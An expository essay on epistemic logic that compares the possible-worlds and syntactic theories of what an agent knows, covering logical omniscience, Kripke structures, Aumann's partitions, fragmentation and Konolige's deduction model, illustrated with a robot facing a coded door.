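# Possible-worlds and syntactic theories of an agent's knowledge

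## What a theory of an agent's knowledge has to specify

A theory of an agent's knowledge is a rule for deciding what a given agent knows in given circumstances. The agent may be a person, a company, a computer program or a robot. Logicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have mostly used one of two rules. The first uses possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. Under this possible-worlds theory, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world it has not ruled out. Under the syntactic theory, an agent knows the sentences in a specified set, such as those in its memory or those it can derive from them. The two rules disagree about ordinary cases, and each has consequences that few people accept without qualification.

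Neither rule defines knowledge, as Moore (1980) made explicit in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*. Explaining what knowledge is belongs to epistemology. Moore wanted computers to reason about what people know and can therefore do, which required only a correct description of how knowledge behaves. He did require that knowledge be true, so a person can believe something false but cannot know it. True belief is not enough for knowledge. In Moore's example, a compulsive gambler who is certain that his number will come up has no better claim to knowledge on the rare occasions when it does. Philosophers have long disputed what must be added to true belief, a question neither theory addresses. Much of the literature on the two theories deals with belief instead of knowledge, since the formal structure is nearly the same without the requirement of truth.

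### A robot, a door and a track

A robot stands in front of a locked door with a display and a keypad. The display reads 8,633, and the door opens when someone types the smaller prime factor of that number. Since 8,633 = 89 × 97, and both factors are prime, the code is 89. The robot has read the display and has the rule in memory, but it has not yet done any arithmetic.

The robot also stands on a straight track one metre long, x metres from the left-hand end, where x can be any real number from 0 up to 1. Its 8-bit position sensor divides the track into 2⁸ = 256 equal stretches, each about 3.9 millimetres long, and returns the number of the stretch the robot is in, counting from 0. If the sensor makes no errors and the reading is 137, then x is at least 137/256 and less than 138/256, or roughly between 0.5352 and 0.5391.

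On the possible-worlds theory, the robot knows the code. It has ruled out every world in which the display shows a different number or the lock works differently. The code is 89 in every remaining world, because 8,633 has the same prime factors in every consistent world. So on this theory the robot knows the code before it has divided anything, which is odd, because it could not yet type it in. The oddity is small for 8,633, since a robot that tries the primes in order succeeds on the 24th, but the same result holds for a number several hundred digits long. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella give the example of computer security, where one wants to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large composite number. An adversary who knew all the consequences of what it knew would already have the factors. This is the problem of logical omniscience, that the theory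 makes every agent know every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows.

The syntactic theory does better here, at least at first. The robot's memory contains sentences for the number on the display and for the rule, but none to the effect that the code is 89. If the specified set is the contents of memory, the robot does not know the code until its division routine finishes and stores the result. But this result depends on the choice of set. If the set contains whatever follows from the stored sentences by the full rules of logic and arithmetic, it includes the code from the start, along with the factors of every other number the display might have shown. If it contains only the stored sentences, the robot could know that the display reads 8,633 and the sensor reads 137 without knowing that the sensor reads 137 and the display reads 8,633.

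The difficulties are different for the position x. The possible-worlds theory can easily represent the sensor reading by leaving only the worlds in which x lies in the 137th stretch, counting from 0. But it also allows a robot that has ruled out every position but one, and so knows x exactly, to infinitely many decimal places that no memory could store. The syntactic theory represents the sensor reading with one short sentence, "137/256 ≤ x < 138/256". Yet for nearly every point on the track, the robot's language has no sentence that puts the robot at exactly that point. Whether this is a defect depends on whether any agent could ever know that it was at exactly such a point.

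### Worlds, propositions and sentences

A possible world settles every question under discussion, and no others. For the robot, it fixes the number on the display, the rule of the lock, the sensor reading and the value of x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives a smaller example. Zoe cannot see the yard and wonders whether there is a hen in it and whether there is a dog, so there are four possible worlds. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks, so when there is a hen and no dog, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen but cannot tell the other two apart. Those two make up her information cell, the set of worlds an agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The robot's information cell contains infinitely many worlds, one or more for each position in the stretch.

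The term "world" sounds grander than the idea it names. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, reports that Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish philosopher who did most to found the theory, came to prefer "scenarios" and called the usual term a symptom of "intellectual megalomania". Moore thought that whether such worlds exist did not matter for his purposes, just as an electrical engineer doesn't have to believe in imaginary numbers for the circuits to work.

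A proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely those in which something is the case. That the robot is in the left half of the track is the set of worlds in which x is less than 1/2. Economists call such a set an event. A sentence, by contrast, is a finite string of symbols in a formal language, that is, a language with a fixed alphabet and exact rules of grammar, and it is true or false at each world. Different sentences can express the same proposition. Take these two:

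- The code is 89.
- The code is the smaller prime factor of 8,633.

The two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express the same proposition. If what an agent knows is propositions, the agent cannot know one without the other. But the robot has stored only the second sentence. Most of the disagreement between the two theories comes from this difference between propositions and sentences.

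To talk about knowledge within a formal language, logicians add a knowledge operator, the symbol K. Put before a sentence φ (the Greek letter phi stands for any sentence), it forms a new sentence Kφ, which means that the agent knows φ. One can apply it again: KKφ means that the agent knows that it knows φ. Halpern and Pucella set out, for a single agent, when such a sentence is true at a world w:

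- Possible-worlds theory: Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible.
- Syntactic theory: Kφ is true at w if and only if φ belongs to C(w), the set of sentences listed as what the agent knows at w.

The two theories treat "and" and "not" the same way and differ only in their clause for K. Whether the agent knows φ depends on which worlds φ is true in under the possible-worlds clause, and on the exact sequence of symbols in φ under the syntactic clause.

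### Why there are more positions than sentences

A set is countable if one can list its members in a sequence so that each appears after finitely many steps. Every finite set is countable, and so is the set of whole numbers.

The sentences of any language with a finite alphabet can also be listed. With 100 symbols, for example, there are 100ⁿ strings of length n, so there are finitely many strings of each length. We can list the strings of length one in alphabetical order, then those of length two, and so on. Every string has a place in this list because only finitely many others come before it. Removing the ungrammatical strings leaves a list of all the sentences.

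The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no list contains them all. The proof is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891. Suppose someone offers a complete list r₁, r₂, r₃, …, with each number written out as an infinite decimal. Build a number d as follows: its nth digit is 5, unless the nth digit of rₙ is 5, in which case it is 6. Then d differs from r₁ in the first decimal place, from r₂ in the second, and from every rₙ in the nth. So d is not on the list, and the list was not complete after all. (A few numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.4999… and 0.5000…, but a number made up of 5s and 6s has only one, so d cannot be a listed number in disguise.)

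The same trick fails against the list of sentences, because it builds an infinite string and every sentence is finite. The robot's track therefore has more positions than there are sentences to describe them, however rich the language. An infinite set of sentences can sometimes single out a position that no single sentence can, which gives the syntactic theory some flexibility.

### How the two theories arose

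The formal study of knowledge in its present form goes back to G. H. von Wright's work of 1951, and Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the idea that an agent knows what holds in every world compatible with its knowledge. Hintikka first worked with sets of sentences, which he called model sets, and recast the theory in terms of worlds only in 1969. The economist Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, worked with events instead of sentences. He proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for some event are common knowledge (both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those revised probabilities are equal. In artificial intelligence the two theories appeared almost together, and Moore contributed to both. His thesis, submitted to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in February 1979 and issued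 in revised form in 1980, built a theory of knowledge and action on Hintikka's worlds. In the same year he circulated a paper with Gary Hendrix that favored the syntactic theory for belief. In the published version, *Computational Models Of Beliefs and The Semantics Of Belief-Sentences*, Moore and Hendrix (1982) argued that an account based on computational models of belief escapes some of the difficulties of possible worlds. Konolige (1984) developed a logic for the syntactic theory in his thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, which led to a book in 1986. His agent has an initial stock of beliefs in an internal language and a process of deduction that derives some of their consequences but not necessarily all.

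### Four tests

Moore takes three standards for a theory of an agent's knowledge from a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. A representation is metaphysically adequate if it can describe every aspect of reality, epistemologically adequate if one can use it in practice to express the knowledge an intelligent being actually has, and heuristically adequate if it can also express knowledge of how to solve problems. A wave equation for the whole universe might meet the first standard but would fail the second. Four similar tests suit a theory of the robot's knowledge.

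*Does the theory ascribe only knowledge the agent could have?* The door code is the obvious case, but "could have" needs a careful definition. Moore observes that most people explicitly know that 2 is even but not that 38,194,604 is even, though they can tell at once from the last digit. It would be pedantic to deny that they know this, but absurd to credit them in the same way with knowing the factors of a number several hundred digits long. Moore treats the principle that people know the consequences of what they know as a "plausible implication", which one accepts in a given case until there is evidence against it. This is sensible for the simple inferences in his examples, but it doesn't specify which inferences count as simple.

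*Can the theory express what the agent knows, and what it does not?* Exact positions on the track are one difficulty. Another arises when somebody else describes the agent. Moore discusses the idea of keeping a separate database of the sentences each person knows, which was then popular in artificial intelligence and which he had once advocated himself. Suppose one wants to record that either John knows P or he knows Q, without saying which. Adding "P or Q" to John's database would record only that he knows at least one of them is true, and he could know that without knowing which. Leaving P out of the database also fails to record that John does not know P, since P could also be missing because the program has no information about whether he knows it. An engineer who can see that the robot has finished its division, but cannot see the result, is in the same position.

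*Is the theory consistent?* If K is an operator, it attaches to a sentence that one has to write out in full. Moore points out that this makes "John knows what Bill said" impossible to express. A knowledge predicate applies instead to the name of a sentence, and "what Bill said" can serve as that name. But a language that can name its own sentences can contain sentences about themselves, and Richard Montague proved in 1963 that knowledge predicates with some natural properties lead to contradiction.

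*Could a physical agent behave as the theory implies?* Moore's main example is a safe. Someone may know that dialling the combination will open the safe and still be unable to open it, because he does not know what the combination is. On Moore's analysis, he knows what it is if the description "the combination of the safe" picks out the same number in every world compatible with what he knows. Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, extend this to whole plans: an agent can carry out a plan if it knows what sequence of actions the plan describes. The analysis works well for the safe, where the combination varies from world to world until the person finds it out. It fails for the robot at the door. "The smaller prime factor of 8,633" picks out 89 in every world, so by this criterion the robot already knows which keys to press.

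Moore noticed a gap of this kind and credited McCarthy with pointing it out. The theory does not distinguish a person who can check whether a given number solves a difficult equation from one who can produce the solution. For the robot, checking 89 takes one division, while finding it by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions. The robot on the track has a different, physical limit. If it has only a single 8-bit reading to go on, it can respond to x in at most 256 different ways, however finely a theory divides up the worlds.

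## Knowledge as truth in every world the agent has not ruled out

Logicians and economists state the possible-worlds theory differently, though logical omniscience follows in both versions. Logicians use a formal language and allow several views of what knowledge is like, while economists use only sets of worlds and build in stronger assumptions.

### Kripke structures

Logicians use a Kripke structure, named after the American philosopher Saul Kripke. It has three parts:

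- W, a set of possible worlds with at least one member.
- R, the accessibility relation. It holds between w and v when an agent in w has not ruled out v, and v is then accessible from w.
- V, the valuation, which assigns to each atomic sentence (one without "not", "and" or K) the set of worlds where it is true.

Together these fix the truth value of every sentence at every world. An atomic sentence is true at w if w belongs to the set that V assigns to it. "Not φ" is true at w if φ is not, and "φ and ψ" is true at w if both parts are. For knowledge, the possible-worlds clause becomes:

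Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

Since φ may contain K, the clause also determines what agents know about their own knowledge. In the earlier example, Zoe can hear the hen but not the dog. Let w₁ be the world with a hen and a dog, w₂ the one with only a hen, w₃ the one with only a dog, and w₄ the one with neither. She cannot tell w₁ from w₂, or w₃ from w₄.

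Suppose w₂ is actual. "There is a hen" is true at both w₁ and w₂, so Zoe knows it. "There is a dog" is true at w₁ and false at w₂, so she does not know whether there is a dog. She also knows that she knows there is a hen, because the same two worlds are accessible from both w₁ and w₂, which makes "Zoe knows there is a hen" true at both. By the same reasoning, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she knows that she does not know there is a dog.

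The structure has atomic sentences only for a hen and a dog. Zoe cannot start to wonder about a fox, because standard epistemic logic assumes that the atomic sentences already cover everything an agent could consider.

### Aumann's partitions

In Aumann's version, each agent has a partition of the worlds into information cells, with every world in exactly one cell. If the true world is ω, the agent learns only which cell contains it, written P(ω). The agent knows an event E at ω if every world in P(ω) is also in E. The worlds where this holds form another event, K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}, which the same agent or another agent may also know.

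His own four-world example has two people. The worlds α, β, γ and δ are equally probable, and the event is A = {α, δ}. The first person's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and the second person's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. If the true world is α, the first person is left with α and β, and only α is in A, so the first person gives A a probability of 1/2. The second person is left with α, β and γ, and again only α is in A, so the second person gives A a probability of 1/3.

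Each person knows the other's probability. The first person has ruled out every world except α and β, and the second person's probability is 1/3 in both. The second person knows that the first person's probability is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in both of the first person's cells. But the second person has not ruled out γ, and in γ the first person could not distinguish γ from δ, so would not know whether the second person's probability was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore does not know that the first person knows it. The two can disagree without violating Aumann's theorem, which applies only when the probabilities are common knowledge.

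The reasoning assumes that each person knows the other's partition. Aumann argued that this assumption involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a world already includes how each person gets information in it.

A partition is a special case of an accessibility relation, in which v is accessible from w when both lie in the same cell. This relation is reflexive (every world is accessible from itself), symmetric (if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v) and transitive (a world accessible from an accessible world is itself accessible). Conversely, any relation with these three properties divides the worlds into cells. Aumann's *Interactive epistemology I* later compared partitions with a syntactic approach and showed that the two are in a sense equivalent. The sentences in that approach obey the same laws of knowledge as partitions, so the equivalence does not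 extend to an agent whose knowledge is an arbitrary set of sentences.

### How logical omniscience follows

The derivation needs only the clause for K and the assumption that every world obeys logic.

1. *Valid sentences.* A sentence is valid if it is true at every world of every Kripke structure. A valid sentence is therefore true at every world accessible to the agent, whatever those are, and the agent knows it.
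2. *Known implications.* Suppose the agent knows φ and also knows "if φ then ψ". Both are true at every accessible world. No world can make both true and ψ false, so ψ is true at every accessible world and the agent knows ψ.
3. *Logical consequences.* If φ entails ψ, then "if φ then ψ" is valid, and the agent knows it by step 1. By step 2, an agent that knows φ also knows ψ. For several premises, let φ be their conjunction, which an agent knows if it knows each of them.
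4. *Equivalent sentences.* If φ and ψ entail each other, step 3 applies in both directions, so the agent knows both or neither.

With partitions, the proof takes one line. If P(ω) lies inside E and E lies inside F, then P(ω) lies inside F. Equivalent sentences need no separate treatment because they correspond to the same event.

Jago lists seven conditions called logical omniscience and observes that the strongest is closure under entailment, the result of step 3. Some weaker ones look harmless, such as the condition that anyone who knows "φ and ψ" knows φ. A less harmless one is that anyone who knows φ also knows "φ or ψ", whatever ψ is about.

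Equivalence causes problems even when the reasoning is easy. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that his country could avoid a war with France. That is logically equivalent to saying that England could avoid a war with France and either could or could not avoid a nuclear one. But it would be odd to say that William, who died in 1702, knew the longer sentence, because he had no concept of a nuclear weapon. The robot at the door has all the concepts it needs and lacks only the result of a calculation, so a theory that handles William's case might still fail to handle the robot's.

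With partitions, it follows in one step that the robot at the door knows the code. Let D be the event that the display reads 8,633, and L the event that the lock opens to the smaller prime factor of the number displayed. The robot's cell lies inside both events, and the code is 89 at every world in both, so a robot that knows the number and the rule also knows the code.

This argument assumes that every world obeys arithmetic as well as logic. In a simple enough language, "8,633 = 89 × 97" would be an atomic sentence, and a valuation could make it false at some worlds. But letting arithmetic vary between worlds would avoid the problem only for arithmetical locks. A lock could instead require the agent to work out whether some long combination of 100 atomic sentences is true no matter which of those sentences are true. Checking every case would take a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, more than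 10³⁰, yet on the possible-worlds theory every agent would already know the answer.

### Why introspection is a separate matter

Anyone who models knowledge with partitions is also committed to strong claims about self-knowledge. Critics sometimes confuse these claims with logical omniscience, which has a different source. Each principle below except the first holds only if the accessibility relation has a certain property. The principles' names are historical.

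| Principle | What it requires | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| K | If the agent knows φ and knows "if φ then ψ", it knows ψ | None |
| T | Whatever the agent knows is true | Reflexive |
| 4 | If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ | Transitive |
| B | If φ is true, the agent knows that it has not ruled out φ | Symmetric |
| 5 | If the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not | Euclidean: any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

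The logic S5 consists of K, T and 5 together with ordinary logic and the rule that agents know every valid sentence. The other two principles in the table follow from these. S5 is exactly the logic of structures whose accessibility relation comes from a partition.

Principle 5, negative introspection, is the easiest to doubt. Suppose Zoe hears the hen whenever it clucks but doesn't notice silence. When there is a hen, she rules out w₃ and w₄ as before. When there is no hen, she rules out none of the four worlds. In w₃, then, she does not know that there is a hen. But she does not know that she doesn't know it, since she has not ruled out w₁, where she does know. Principle 5 fails, and so does B, but T and 4 still hold, which leaves the weaker logic S4.

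This less attentive Zoe is still logically omniscient. She knows every valid sentence about hens and dogs and every consequence of what she hears. Giving up principle 4 as well would not change this. Neither would giving up T, as one does to model belief, where an agent can rule out the actual world by mistake. The omniscience remains because K holds in every Kripke structure.

### Three premises that cannot all be true

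The case against the theory comes down to three claims:

- An agent knows whatever is true at every world it has not ruled out.
- Every world it has not ruled out obeys the laws of logic.
- Some agents know a sentence without knowing all that follows from it.

Jago sets out a four-premise version of the argument that Hintikka gave in 1975. Hintikka took it as obvious that people miss some consequences of what they know. Jago points out that the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem taught mathematicians something. This answers a possible objection that deduction never teaches anybody anything because a valid conclusion is already contained in its premises. Hintikka responded to the argument by admitting impossible worlds, which need not obey logic. On the syntactic theory, knowledge is not truth at a set of worlds.

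Other theorists have allowed only possible worlds. Stalnaker and the American philosopher David Lewis had a reason beyond mathematical convenience, since both held that a belief is a state that guides action, whatever words the believer might use for it. Defenders of this approach have idealised the agent, reinterpreted mathematical ignorance, or divided the agent's information into parts.

### Idealisation

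Hintikka's first response, in *Knowledge and Belief*, was that K stands for something other than everyday knowledge. Suppose a man says that he knows p but does not know whether q, and an argument he would accept shows that q follows from p. Hintikka called it indefensible for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q. On this reading, the logic describes which claims a person can defend together, and it doesn't matter that people overlook consequences.

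Jago shows that this is hard to make precise. If the test is whether the man would accept the argument, the closure principles fail, because some sentences are too long for anyone to take in and some people reject standard rules of logic. If the test is whether a proof exists, the principles hold, but only because "indefensible" now means "contrary to what one can prove". That definition gives no independent reason to apply the principles to knowledge. Roderick Chisholm noticed this circularity early on.

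Smithies (2015) gives a more substantial defence in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, and argues that ideal rationality does require logical omniscience. On this account, the logical facts themselves justify a belief about logic, rather than anything about the thinker's reasoning or experience. So a person has justification for believing every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out.

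An example from *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) shows the limits of this ideal standard. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer to a logic problem by noon. Experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away, but Moriarty has left the answer on a note that Watson could read with very little effort. Reading it is obviously reasonable, yet standard decision theory implies otherwise, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Watson would therefore already be certain of the answer, and reading the note would be wasted effort. If we keep the ideal standard but say that Watson, being human, should follow a different one, then the theory of ideal agents gives no advice to any agent, including the robot, that has to work things out or look them up.

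A third defence, given by Yap in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, treats epistemic logic as descriptive, not as an account of how anyone ought to think, and compares its models to the idealised models of science. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests that we can trust the theory when the details it leaves out have little effect on what we want to explain. A model without friction, for example, can be used to predict how a steel ball rolls down a polished slope, but it can't be used to explain how brakes work.

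Aumann illustrates his theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. One person sees a toss land heads and puts the probability of heads next time at 2/3. Another sees a different toss land tails and says 1/3. When they exchange figures, each can tell what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. As with the polished slope, the idealization does little harm here. The model treats the inference as instantaneous, which hardly matters when the inference is this short but does matter at the door, where the inference is the whole task.

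Computer scientists often read K as implicit knowledge, meaning everything that follows from the information available to an agent. This reading is legitimate and is enough for some purposes, but, as Jago notes, they still need a theory of explicit knowledge.

### Mathematical ignorance as ignorance about sentences

Stalnaker tried to describe what real people fail to know without giving up possible worlds. If propositions are sets of worlds, the only necessarily true proposition is the set of all worlds. Every truth of mathematics, including "2 + 2 = 4", expresses that proposition. Everybody knows it, because the worlds an agent has not ruled out always belong to the set of all worlds.

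Stalnaker's metalinguistic proposal is that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are ignorant of something about language. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, gives the example of Ola, who does not seem to know that 5,801 is prime. On this proposal, Ola does not know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary proposition. This fact is contingent, because the sentence could have meant something else. There is a separate fact of this kind for each mathematical sentence, so Ola can know some and not others.

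Many people find it implausible that mathematical ignorance is ignorance of meaning. Soysal suggests that it makes more sense if mathematicians investigate whether sentences follow from axioms that fix what the terms mean. Hartry Field gives a harder case. Consider the claims that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with ruler and compass, and that some ordinary map needs more than four colours. They are the same proposition, since neither is true at any world. Yet someone who believes the first will reach for a compass, and someone who believes the second will reach for coloured pencils. Field doubted that different attitudes to sentences could explain this. The robot raises a similar difficulty, because the event that pressing 8 and then 9 opens the door involves keys and a door but no sentence.

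Stalnaker could answer that the robot knows the rule of the lock only as a sentence that it takes to be true. Perhaps it has not ruled out worlds where "prime factor" means something slightly different and other keys open the door. But this answer fails if the robot also knows the rules that govern its numerals and the words "prime factor". That is an instance of a general difficulty, the closure problem, which Soysal sets out as follows:

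1. Ola knows that each axiom of some mathematical system expresses a necessary truth.
2. She knows that if the axioms express necessary truths, so does any sentence that the system's rules derive from them.
3. The sentence S is derivable. This is itself a necessary truth, so she knows it.
4. These three facts entail that S expresses a necessary truth. By closure under entailment, she knows that it does.

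S could be any theorem, so Ola again knows every theorem of the system, now under the description "this sentence expresses a necessary truth". Stalnaker raised this objection himself in 1984 and accepted that his proposal alone could not answer it.

One weaker version of the objection starts from the claim that any competent speaker knows that "197 × 49 = 9,653" means that 197 × 49 = 9,653. The equation is a necessary truth, which everyone knows on the possible-worlds account, so every competent speaker would know that the sentence is true. Stalnaker replies that the speaker knows only that the whole statement about meaning is true, and may not know which proposition that statement expresses. This reply does not help with Ola, who knows the axioms and rules in the ordinary way, as anyone who has learned the system does.

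Soysal keeps the metalinguistic proposal and deals with the closure problem by abandoning closure. To know, Ola must have the information, in the possible-worlds sense, and must also have an algorithm that would reliably answer "true" within some limit on time and effort. The drawback is that truth at every accessible world, though still necessary for knowledge, is no longer sufficient.

The proposal has also met resistance in metaphysics, the study of what exists and what its nature is. Most metaphysical claims are necessary if true, so on Lewis's view everyone trivially knows the true ones. *The Problem of Metaphysical Omniscience* considers whether metaphysicians might instead be asking contingent questions about our concepts, and finds some promise in the idea but no satisfactory solution.

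### Fragmentation

Stalnaker answered the closure problem by dividing an agent's beliefs into separate states. In 1982 Lewis had described his own case, in which he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, so a single set of worlds that fit all three would be empty. Lewis's explanation was that he relied on different beliefs on different occasions and had never brought all three together.

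In a fragmented model, an agent has several sets of worlds, each in force for certain situations or tasks. Each set on its own obeys the standard theory, but the agent does not necessarily combine them. The example of Zoe's yard shows how closure can then fail. Suppose w₁ is now the actual world, so there is both a hen and a dog. Zoe hears the hen, which leaves {w₁, w₂}. Last week the farmer told her that a dog always guards the hen, which rules out only w₂ and leaves {w₁, w₃, w₄}. Neither set lies inside {w₁, w₃}, the event that there is a dog. So Zoe knows that there is a hen and that if there is a hen there is a dog, but she does not know from either set alone that there is a dog. On this account, deduction is the combining of fragments, so Zoe deduces that there is a dog when she combines the two sets and only w₁ remains.

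Ordinary memory offers independent support. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who cannot say who lives in apartment 23-H when asked. But when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. Neither saying simply that he has the information nor saying that he lacks it accounts for both responses. Their "access table" lists the information available to a person under each condition, such as hearing a name or an apartment number. For decisions, each row contains a probability function over possible worlds, and the person should choose the best option according to the function in the row for their current condition.

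Elga and Rayo need more than one probability function to model partial competence, because a single function that respects every obvious entailment must also respect some that are not obvious. Anyone who understands "and" should think "it is sunny" at least as probable as "it is sunny and windy", but nobody should have to be certain of every theorem. It seems natural to require only that a person find a sentence at least as probable as any sentence that obviously entails it. But if A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then a single function that meets this requirement must make Aₙ at least as probable as A₁, however hard it is to see the connection between them. Elga and Rayo therefore let the function change as the person's attention moves from one sentence to the next, with each function respecting only the entailments that are obvious at that point.

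Critics accept that minds are sometimes fragmented but deny that this explains every missed consequence. Soysal returns to Ola, whose only task is to find a proof of S. She has written all the axioms and rules on one sheet in front of her, so it is hard to see which axiom she is failing to consider. Similarly, a chess player can overlook a forced mate while remembering how all the pieces move.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, turn this into a proof. Suppose that, within one fragment, a person knows that certain premises are true and knows the rules of inference needed to derive a distant conclusion from them. The first step of the derivation is then true at every world in the fragment, and so is each later step, including the conclusion. The person therefore knows the conclusion within that fragment. Two premises and the rules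 for two connectives, such as "not" and "if", are enough to derive extremely complicated conclusions.

The first of two solutions that Bjerring and Tang consider is to make the fragments so small that none contains both the premises and the rules. They know of no psychological evidence for this, but that would not trouble Elga and Rayo, who do not intend the rows of an access table to match parts of the mind. Whatever the psychology, if a person's knowledge of a simple rule can always be missing from the fragment in use, the model no longer predicts that someone who knows "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will conclude that there are many fountains in Rome. The model would then allow almost any failure of reasoning, whereas Elga and Rayo wanted to describe people who are competent at logic without being omniscient.

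The other way out is to say that a person may know a rule in general but fail to recognise an instance of it. This does happen, usually when a formula is so long that its structure is hard to see. Bjerring and Tang reply that this explanation isn't available for the people in their proof, who understand the sentences involved, and say they see no other.

The robot's case is worse for fragmentation than Ola's, because a single premise is enough and there is nothing to combine. Every world in which the display reads 8,633 is a world in which it shows a number whose smallest prime factor is 89. An access table can still have a row for "asked to type the factor" in which the robot lacks the information that the code is 89. But in every world where the code is not 89, the display shows some other number or the lock follows another rule. In that row, then, the robot must lack information about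 the display or the lock, even while it is reading the display and consulting the rule. Elga and Rayo accept that such a table could become a mere list of dispositions if one split the conditions too finely. They ask for a balance between accounting for as much behaviour as possible and staying systematic. That is sensible, but it does not help here, because the only reason to remove the information from the row is that the robot has not finished its division.

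The philosopher Schwarz still considers fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds. He argues that a chess player who misses an easy checkmate has the relevant information but fails to access it, and is not imagining an impossible position in which the move was safe. A good theory, in his view, should explain what blocks the access. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival explanation of limited access, based on how thinkers process their representations. The processing explanation fits the robot better, since the robot has the digits of 8,633 in memory but has not yet run its division routine on them.

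## Knowledge as a set of sentences the agent holds

In the syntactic theory, the only reason the robot does not know the code is that no sentence on the list of what it knows gives the code. The list alone explains very little, so most work on the theory has been about how sentences get onto it.

### Syntactic structures

Halpern and Pucella define a syntactic structure as a Kripke structure with a list C(w) of known sentences added at each world w. The structure still includes the worlds the agent considers possible, but the knowledge operator K now depends only on the list.

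Since the definition puts no conditions on C, no closure law holds. An agent can know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, as in a structure with a single world w where C(w) contains only "p" and "if p then q". If C(w) contains only "p and q", the agent knows "p and q" but does not know p. The agent may also know both p and its negation, know something false, or know nothing at all.

Halpern and Pucella state the general result that for any set of sentences, some syntactic structure has an agent that knows exactly those sentences. The only valid sentences are therefore those that are valid in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") when each Kφ is treated as an atomic sentence. This means that valid sentences about knowledge are all about as uninformative as "Either the agent knows p or it does not".

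Allowing only sentences true at w into C(w) restores the requirement that knowledge be true. The agent then cannot know both p and its negation, since they are never true together. It can still know p and "if p then q" without knowing q.

### The deduction model

For a computer, the obvious source of the list of sentences is its memory and programs. Moore and Hendrix used computational models of belief to interpret sentences such as "John believes that P". They attributed the difficulties of other approaches to the mistaken assumption that the conditions under which a sentence is true are the same as what a competent speaker knows about its meaning. For example, "the robot believes the code is 89" may be true because of a string of bits in the robot's memory, but an English speaker can understand the sentence without knowing anything about that string.

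Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, gave this picture a mathematical form. He developed it the following year in *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper that Moore and colleagues reprinted in their report. Konolige started from the robot planning programs of the time. A typical program had a list of sentences about its surroundings, rules for inferring further sentences, and a control strategy that decided which rules to apply and when to stop. His deduction structure keeps the list and the rules. It is a pair (B, R), where B is a set of base sentences and R a set of inference rules, and it determines a belief set:

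bel(B, R) = {φ : φ is derivable from B by the rules in R}

Each inference rule must be computable, take a limited number of premises, and never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Konolige was willing to drop the last condition to model the mistakes people make with syllogisms.

An agent's inference rules need not be complete, so its belief set can be closed under those rules without being closed under logical consequence. Suppose the only rule is modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". An agent whose base sentences are "if p then q" and "not q" will never derive "not p", however long it reasons, although "not p" follows from them. Konolige compares such an agent to a student who has to solve x + a = b but has never learned that one may subtract the same quantity from both sides.

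Lack of time can also make an agent's reasoning incomplete. In Konolige's example, two chess programs are about to play, and one learns that the other knows the rules. Chess is a finite game, so the rules determine whether White can force a win. Both programs assume that agents know all the consequences of what they know, so they conclude that the second program already knows whether White can force a win, and that there is no reason to play.

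Konolige's other example varies an old puzzle. A king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three advisers and tells them that at least one dot is white. Each can see the other two dots but not his own. The first adviser says that he doesn't know the colour of his dot, and then the second says the same. In the original puzzle, the third can then work out that his dot is white. If it were black, the second would have realised that his own was white, since otherwise the first would have seen two black dots and known his own colour. In Konolige's version, the third adviser says that he doesn't know either, but that he would if the second were wiser.

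To reason like this, the third adviser has to assume that the second can miss consequences of what they believe, which the possible-worlds theory does not allow. In the deduction model, a sentence about another agent's beliefs refers to another deduction structure, which can have weaker rules. The second adviser may lack a rule for reasoning about the first, or may have wrongly judged the first adviser's answer irrelevant.

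Konolige also proved that if an agent's inference rules are logically complete, his logic of belief reduces to a possible-worlds logic. Logical omniscience is therefore a special case of the deduction model.

### An agent limited to two steps

Suppose an agent holds four sentences: p, p → q, q → r and r → s, where the arrow means "if … then". Its only rule is modus ponens, and it can take two steps.

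| Step | Sentence added | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | p, p → q |
| 2 | r | q, q → r |
| 3 (not taken) | s | r, r → s |

The agent knows r but not s. On the possible-worlds theory, an agent that knew the four original sentences would know s already.

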